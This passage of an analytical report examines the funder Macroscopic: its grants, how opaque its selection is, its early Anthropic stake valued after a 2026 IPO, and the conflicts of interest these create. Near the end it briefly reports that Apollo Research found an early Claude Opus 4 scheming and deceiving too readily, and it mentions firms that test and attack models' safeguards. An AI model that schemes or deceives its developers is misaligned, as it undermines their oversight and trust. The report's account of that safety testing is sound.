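| Institute for Law and AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | EA Forum |
| Eleos AI, Rethink Priorities, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Granted AI, unconfirmed |

None of the recipients in the table works mainly on fanatical ideologies or malevolent people, although Macroscopic names these among its areas of funding.

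### How much it gives

Granted AI puts Macroscopic's 2024 grants at about $10 million. If that is right, CAIF's $3.0 million was about 30% of the total. Macroscopic allocated $30 million for 2025, but that also had to cover investments, so its grants may not have tripled.

Macroscopic planned "up to" $100 million in grants and investments for 2026, but Granted AI's listing wrongly presents the figure as planned grants alone. A charity deciding whether to apply could therefore overestimate the grant money available, since a single large investment in an AI company could use up much of the $100 million. The words "up to" also mean that Macroscopic hasn't committed to spending any of it.

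Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, published its 2025 grants under its former name, Open Philanthropy. They include $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, which is more than half of Macroscopic's reported total giving in 2024, and $3.0 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is about as large as CAIF's payment for 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another major AI safety funder, has a broader remit than Macroscopic and supports work on humanity's long-term survival in general. Macroscopic was a small funder compared with Coefficient Giving in 2024, but it would no longer be if most of the $100 million went to grants.

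### How it chooses

Applicants have little guidance. Granted AI gives a general email address and describes the deadlines as "rolling deadlines or periodic funding windows". It says that nonprofits, universities and individuals anywhere may apply, and that companies may be eligible for investments instead.

After Macroscopic has chosen a grantee, its operations staff carry out due diligence, draw up the agreement, make sure the grantee reports back and help assess the outcome, according to its job notices. The notices do not cover who chooses the grantees, by what criteria, or how many applicants are turned down. The only further detail in its Idealist profile is that Macroscopic does research into its own priorities.

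CAIF, by contrast, has published its number of applicants, its success rate, its approval thresholds and the sums it paid to each institution. It has less choice about disclosure, because British charities of its size must file public accounts, while a Swiss association need not. Outsiders can therefore trace Macroscopic's money more easily after it reaches CAIF than before.

### One funder and a small field

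The case for a specialist funder is strongest at the beginning of a field. In 2021 cooperative AI had a few interested researchers and no charity of its own. A general funder would have had to compare it with better-established work and might reasonably have waited for results. CERR had already decided that conflict between AI systems was among the most important problems, so it could commit $15 million while the field still had few results. The multi-year commitment also let CAIF hire staff and support PhD students, which is hard on annual grants. By the time other partners joined in 2026, CAIF had spent several years building the field, and they might not have joined without that work.

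A field with one funder risks taking on that funder's views. Clifton wrote an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and now helps choose grants at Macroscopic and sits on the board of CAIF. Macroscopic funds both the Center and CAIF. This isn't improper, and in a small field the people who know the subject best often hold several posts. But a researcher who thinks the agenda is mistaken would have to seek support from people who helped write or fund it.

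CAIF's grants are somewhat reassuring here. They have gone to researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and other universities who have careers outside the field, and several of the projects, such as one on AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises, would appeal to people who have never heard of s-risks. Smaller groups that share Macroscopic's philosophy have fewer other sources of funding.

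Grantees also risk losing Macroscopic's funding. Macroscopic appears to have kept paying CAIF despite its own losses in 2021 and 2022. At the end of 2024, CAIF's reserves would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate, long enough to look for another donor. Whether grantees such as the Center on Long-Term Risk have similar reserves depends partly on the size of their grants from Macroscopic, which neither Granted AI nor the EA Forum lists.

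## The investments: Anthropic and other AI companies

Although its purpose is non-commercial, Macroscopic can buy shares in a company and sell them later. It has more to give away if the share price rises and less if the company fails. As an association, it has members but no shareholders, so nobody can take the gain as a dividend. Even if an investment succeeds, the money can't pay for research until the shares are sold.

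A nonprofit might invest to earn a return or to influence how companies build AI, and one investment doesn't always serve both aims. A business that rents out computer chips could be very profitable without making AI safer, and a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour could do valuable work but never repay its investors. In its Idealist profile, Macroscopic describes the recipients of both its grants and its investments as "helping to build a future guided by reason and compassion", but it doesn't mention a target for returns or explain how owning shares would change what a company does.

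### Anthropic's first two funding rounds

Macroscopic's best-known investment is in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. CERR bought shares in the company's first two funding rounds, apparently with money from the FTT gift.

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, the Series A of May 2021. It named five investors: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led the round; James McClave; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and CERR. According to *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, they paid $2.57 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $623 million.

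Sam Bankman-Fried led the Series B in 2022, which raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum. The other investors Anthropic named were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and CERR. Ellison ran Alameda Research and Singh headed engineering at FTX, so half of the six named investors, including Bankman-Fried, came from his companies. CERR also had ties to FTX, though Donnelly had left two years earlier.

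Forge Global lists the Series B at $11.23 a share and a valuation of $4.02 billion. But it dates the round to February 2023, puts the total at $981.5 million and lists Google as an investor. Google probably invested the extra $400 million later, at the same price. Without it, the 2022 valuation would have been about $3.6 billion.

The amount CERR invested in either round is not public. According to court filings in FTX's bankruptcy, the FTX group invested $500 million in the Series B, which leaves about $80 million for all other investors.

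### What the shares are worth now

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported an offering price of $83. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By 3 December the price had reached $122.14 and the valuation almost $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

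Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a similar price for the same day, $119.90, but a valuation of only $1.57 trillion. The two outlets must be using different share counts, about 18 billion at ABC Bourse and 13 billion at Yicai. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering price also implies 18 billion shares, so Yicai probably leaves out some share classes or the shares Anthropic has promised to its staff.

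Since the size of CERR's stake is unknown, the table follows a hypothetical investor who put $1 million into the Series A and never bought or sold shares again. It assumes that each early share became one ordinary share. It also adjusts for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), which would turn the investor's 389,000 original shares into 3.89 million.

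| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Valuation of Anthropic | Value of the stake | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, Series A | $0.257 | $623 million | $1 million | 0.16% |
| February 2023, end of Series B | $1.123 | $4.02 billion | $4.4 million | 0.11% |
| May 2026, Series H | $58.90 | $965 billion | $229 million | 0.024% |
| November 2026, public offering | $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $323 million | 0.022% |
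| 3 December 2026 | $122.14 | Almost $2.2 trillion | $475 million | 0.022% |

The last column shows dilution, which shrinks a stake when a company issues new shares to others. Anthropic's valuation grew about 2,400-fold between the Series A and the public offering, but its share price grew only 323-fold because the number of shares grew more than sevenfold. Ignoring dilution would value a $1 million Series A investment at $2.4 billion instead of $323 million. A million dollars invested in the Series B would have become about $74 million at the offering price.

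Polaris reportedly had $150 million of assets in early 2023, about $30 million of it on FTX. If all the rest had been Anthropic shares, valued at the Series B price, Polaris would have owned about 107 million of today's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the offering price. This is a loose upper limit, and the real stake is probably much smaller, since Polaris likely had other assets too. But the limit doesn't hold if the $150 million included the shares at the price CERR paid for them, which is how some charities value shares that have no market price.

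Macroscopic's spending plans are also indirect evidence that the stake has become valuable. Its allocations for 2025 and 2026 total up to $130 million, more than everything Polaris had outside FTX in early 2023, and its Idealist profile says it expects to spend "significantly more capital in the years ahead". A funder could hardly plan this without new donors or a large rise in its assets, and the Anthropic shares are the most obvious source of a rise.

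### Whether Macroscopic has sold

Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the public offering for almost $2 billion. Anthropic did not name them in its announcement, and there is no known report of a sale by Macroscopic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to selling stockholders "identified in this prospectus", so the final prospectus probably names them. Macroscopic could also have sold shares privately in earlier years, which might have left no public record.

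The EA Forum entry lists both Anthropic rounds under "past investments". This is weak evidence that Macroscopic has sold its stake, since the entry also lists "past grants", where "past" only means that the grants have already been made.

If Macroscopic still has its shares, it may not be free to sell them. Early investors usually agree before a public offering not to sell for some months, so that they don't flood the market. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Michael Kramer wrote that insiders had billions of shares under such restrictions and warned that the extra supply could lower the price over the next year. The shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $82 within a week and were above $110 again by 1 December. The imaginary investor's stake would have lost more than $100 million and regained it in less than two weeks.

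### The rest of the portfolio

A May 2026 copy of Macroscopic's website lists eight other investments. Any later deals would be missing, and the amounts invested are not public. Macroscopic's reasons for each investment can only be inferred from what the companies do.

Two of the companies sell safety work. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI models deceive their developers or secretly pursue their own goals. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, attacks models to find ways around their safeguards and sells protection against such attacks. Both companies fit Macroscopic's concerns about dangerous AI systems and people who misuse them. They could also make money, since AI companies need more testing as their models become more capable.

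The case for influence is weaker for three other companies. FutureSearch builds AI agents that do research and make forecasts, which might help governments and charities plan but would be just as useful to a hedge fund. RunRL helps customers train models by reinforcement learning, mainly for the customers' own tasks. The San Francisco Compute Company runs a market where people buy and sell time on clusters of AI chips. Cheaper access to chips doesn't obviously help a funder that wants to keep them away from would-be tyrants, though a marketplace that checks who its customers are could help enforce restrictions. For RunRL and the San Francisco Compute Company, a financial return seems the more likely aim.

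The remaining three pass money or help on to younger companies. Seldon Lab runs a programme for start-ups in AI safety and security, while Halcyon Ventures and Mythos Ventures are investment firms with an interest in the risks of advanced AI. Through them, Macroscopic can back many small companies without judging each one itself. But it gives up some control over where the money goes, and outsiders cannot easily tell which start-ups it has supported.

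### The argument over funding AI developers

Critics of safety-minded investment in AI companies argue that it helped start another competitor in a race they consider dangerous. In 2021 Anthropic expected to focus on research "in the immediate term", especially on making large models more reliable and easier to interpret. It is now one of the main competitors. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, and that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language model APIs.

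The first two rounds only partly support the usual defence, which is that ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic anyway. None of the investors Anthropic named in those rounds was a venture capital firm or a technology company. Forge Global's longer list for the Series A includes several venture firms, but it can't be very reliable, because it includes McClave twice, as James and as Jim.

Commercial investors arrived in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. According to Forge Global, they paid $11.23 a share in the Series C that May, the same price CERR and Bankman-Fried had paid the year before. Since they paid no more after chatbots had become popular, they might well have offered less in 2022, or waited. The comparison is imperfect because technology shares had fallen in the meantime. Still, it suggests that Anthropic would have raised money eventually, but perhaps not as much, as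 early or on such good terms.

CERR's own contribution would have been easier to replace. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt were all rich enough to cover a modest extra sum in the Series A, and at most $80 million of the Series B came from outside the FTX group. CERR's decision to invest therefore probably made little difference to whether Anthropic got started.

If others would have bought the same shares, the charge that CERR fuelled a race is weaker. But in that case CERR's purchase did not make AI safer either, and the financial return has to justify it. If CERR's money did make a difference, CERR shares responsibility for Anthropic's effect on competition as well as for any good the company does.

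The return alone is a strong argument for investing the money before granting it. At the offering price, each $1 million invested in the Series A could fund Macroscopic for three years at its maximum 2026 budget. Early grants to a new field can be worth much more than later ones, but it is hard to believe they are worth 300 times more. The argument relies on hindsight, however, because most start-ups fail and nobody in 2021 could have counted on a 323-fold gain.

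Influence is a weaker justification, at least now. Under the structure in Anthropic's registration statement, the co-founders' special class of shares has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. A shareholder with a few hundredths of a percent has practically no say. Early investors who cared about safety may have mattered by letting the founders avoid backers who wanted products quickly, but there is no public evidence that CERR affected any particular decision.

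The value of a safety-minded developer depends on what it does differently. A news summary at Forge Global reports that Anthropic had paused training its next-generation model for more than a month over security concerns. Defenders can fairly cite the pause as restraint, but the same item reports that Anthropic disclosed security breaches involving AI, which critics can cite as harm from having another developer at the frontier.

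### Dependence and conflicts of interest

The critics' other complaint, that safety funders now depend on Anthropic's success, is stronger. If Macroscopic has kept its shares, its future grants will depend on the value of one company, much as its wealth once depended on the price of cryptocurrency. It could reduce this risk by selling gradually once it is free to sell.

The problem extends beyond Macroscopic. Moskovitz is a main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Three of the best-known funders of AI safety research therefore have links to people or organizations that bought Anthropic shares in 2021. A researcher who wants to argue that Anthropic should slow down, or should not exist, may have to ask one of them for money. Even if all three funders are fair, applicants may soften their criticism without being asked.

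Macroscopic's grants overlap with its investments in several places. Amodei sat on CAIF's board with Macroscopic's president while Macroscopic funded nearly all of CAIF's work. Macroscopic has also funded the Institute for Law and AI, and strict AI laws could lower the value of Anthropic's shares, or raise it if they hurt competitors more.

Macroscopic's investment in Apollo Research creates a more direct conflict of interest, because Macroscopic has also invested in Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived too readily, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model. If Macroscopic had already invested in Apollo by then, sharing an investor with Anthropic evidently did not stop Apollo from advising against the release, but the date of that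 investment is not public.
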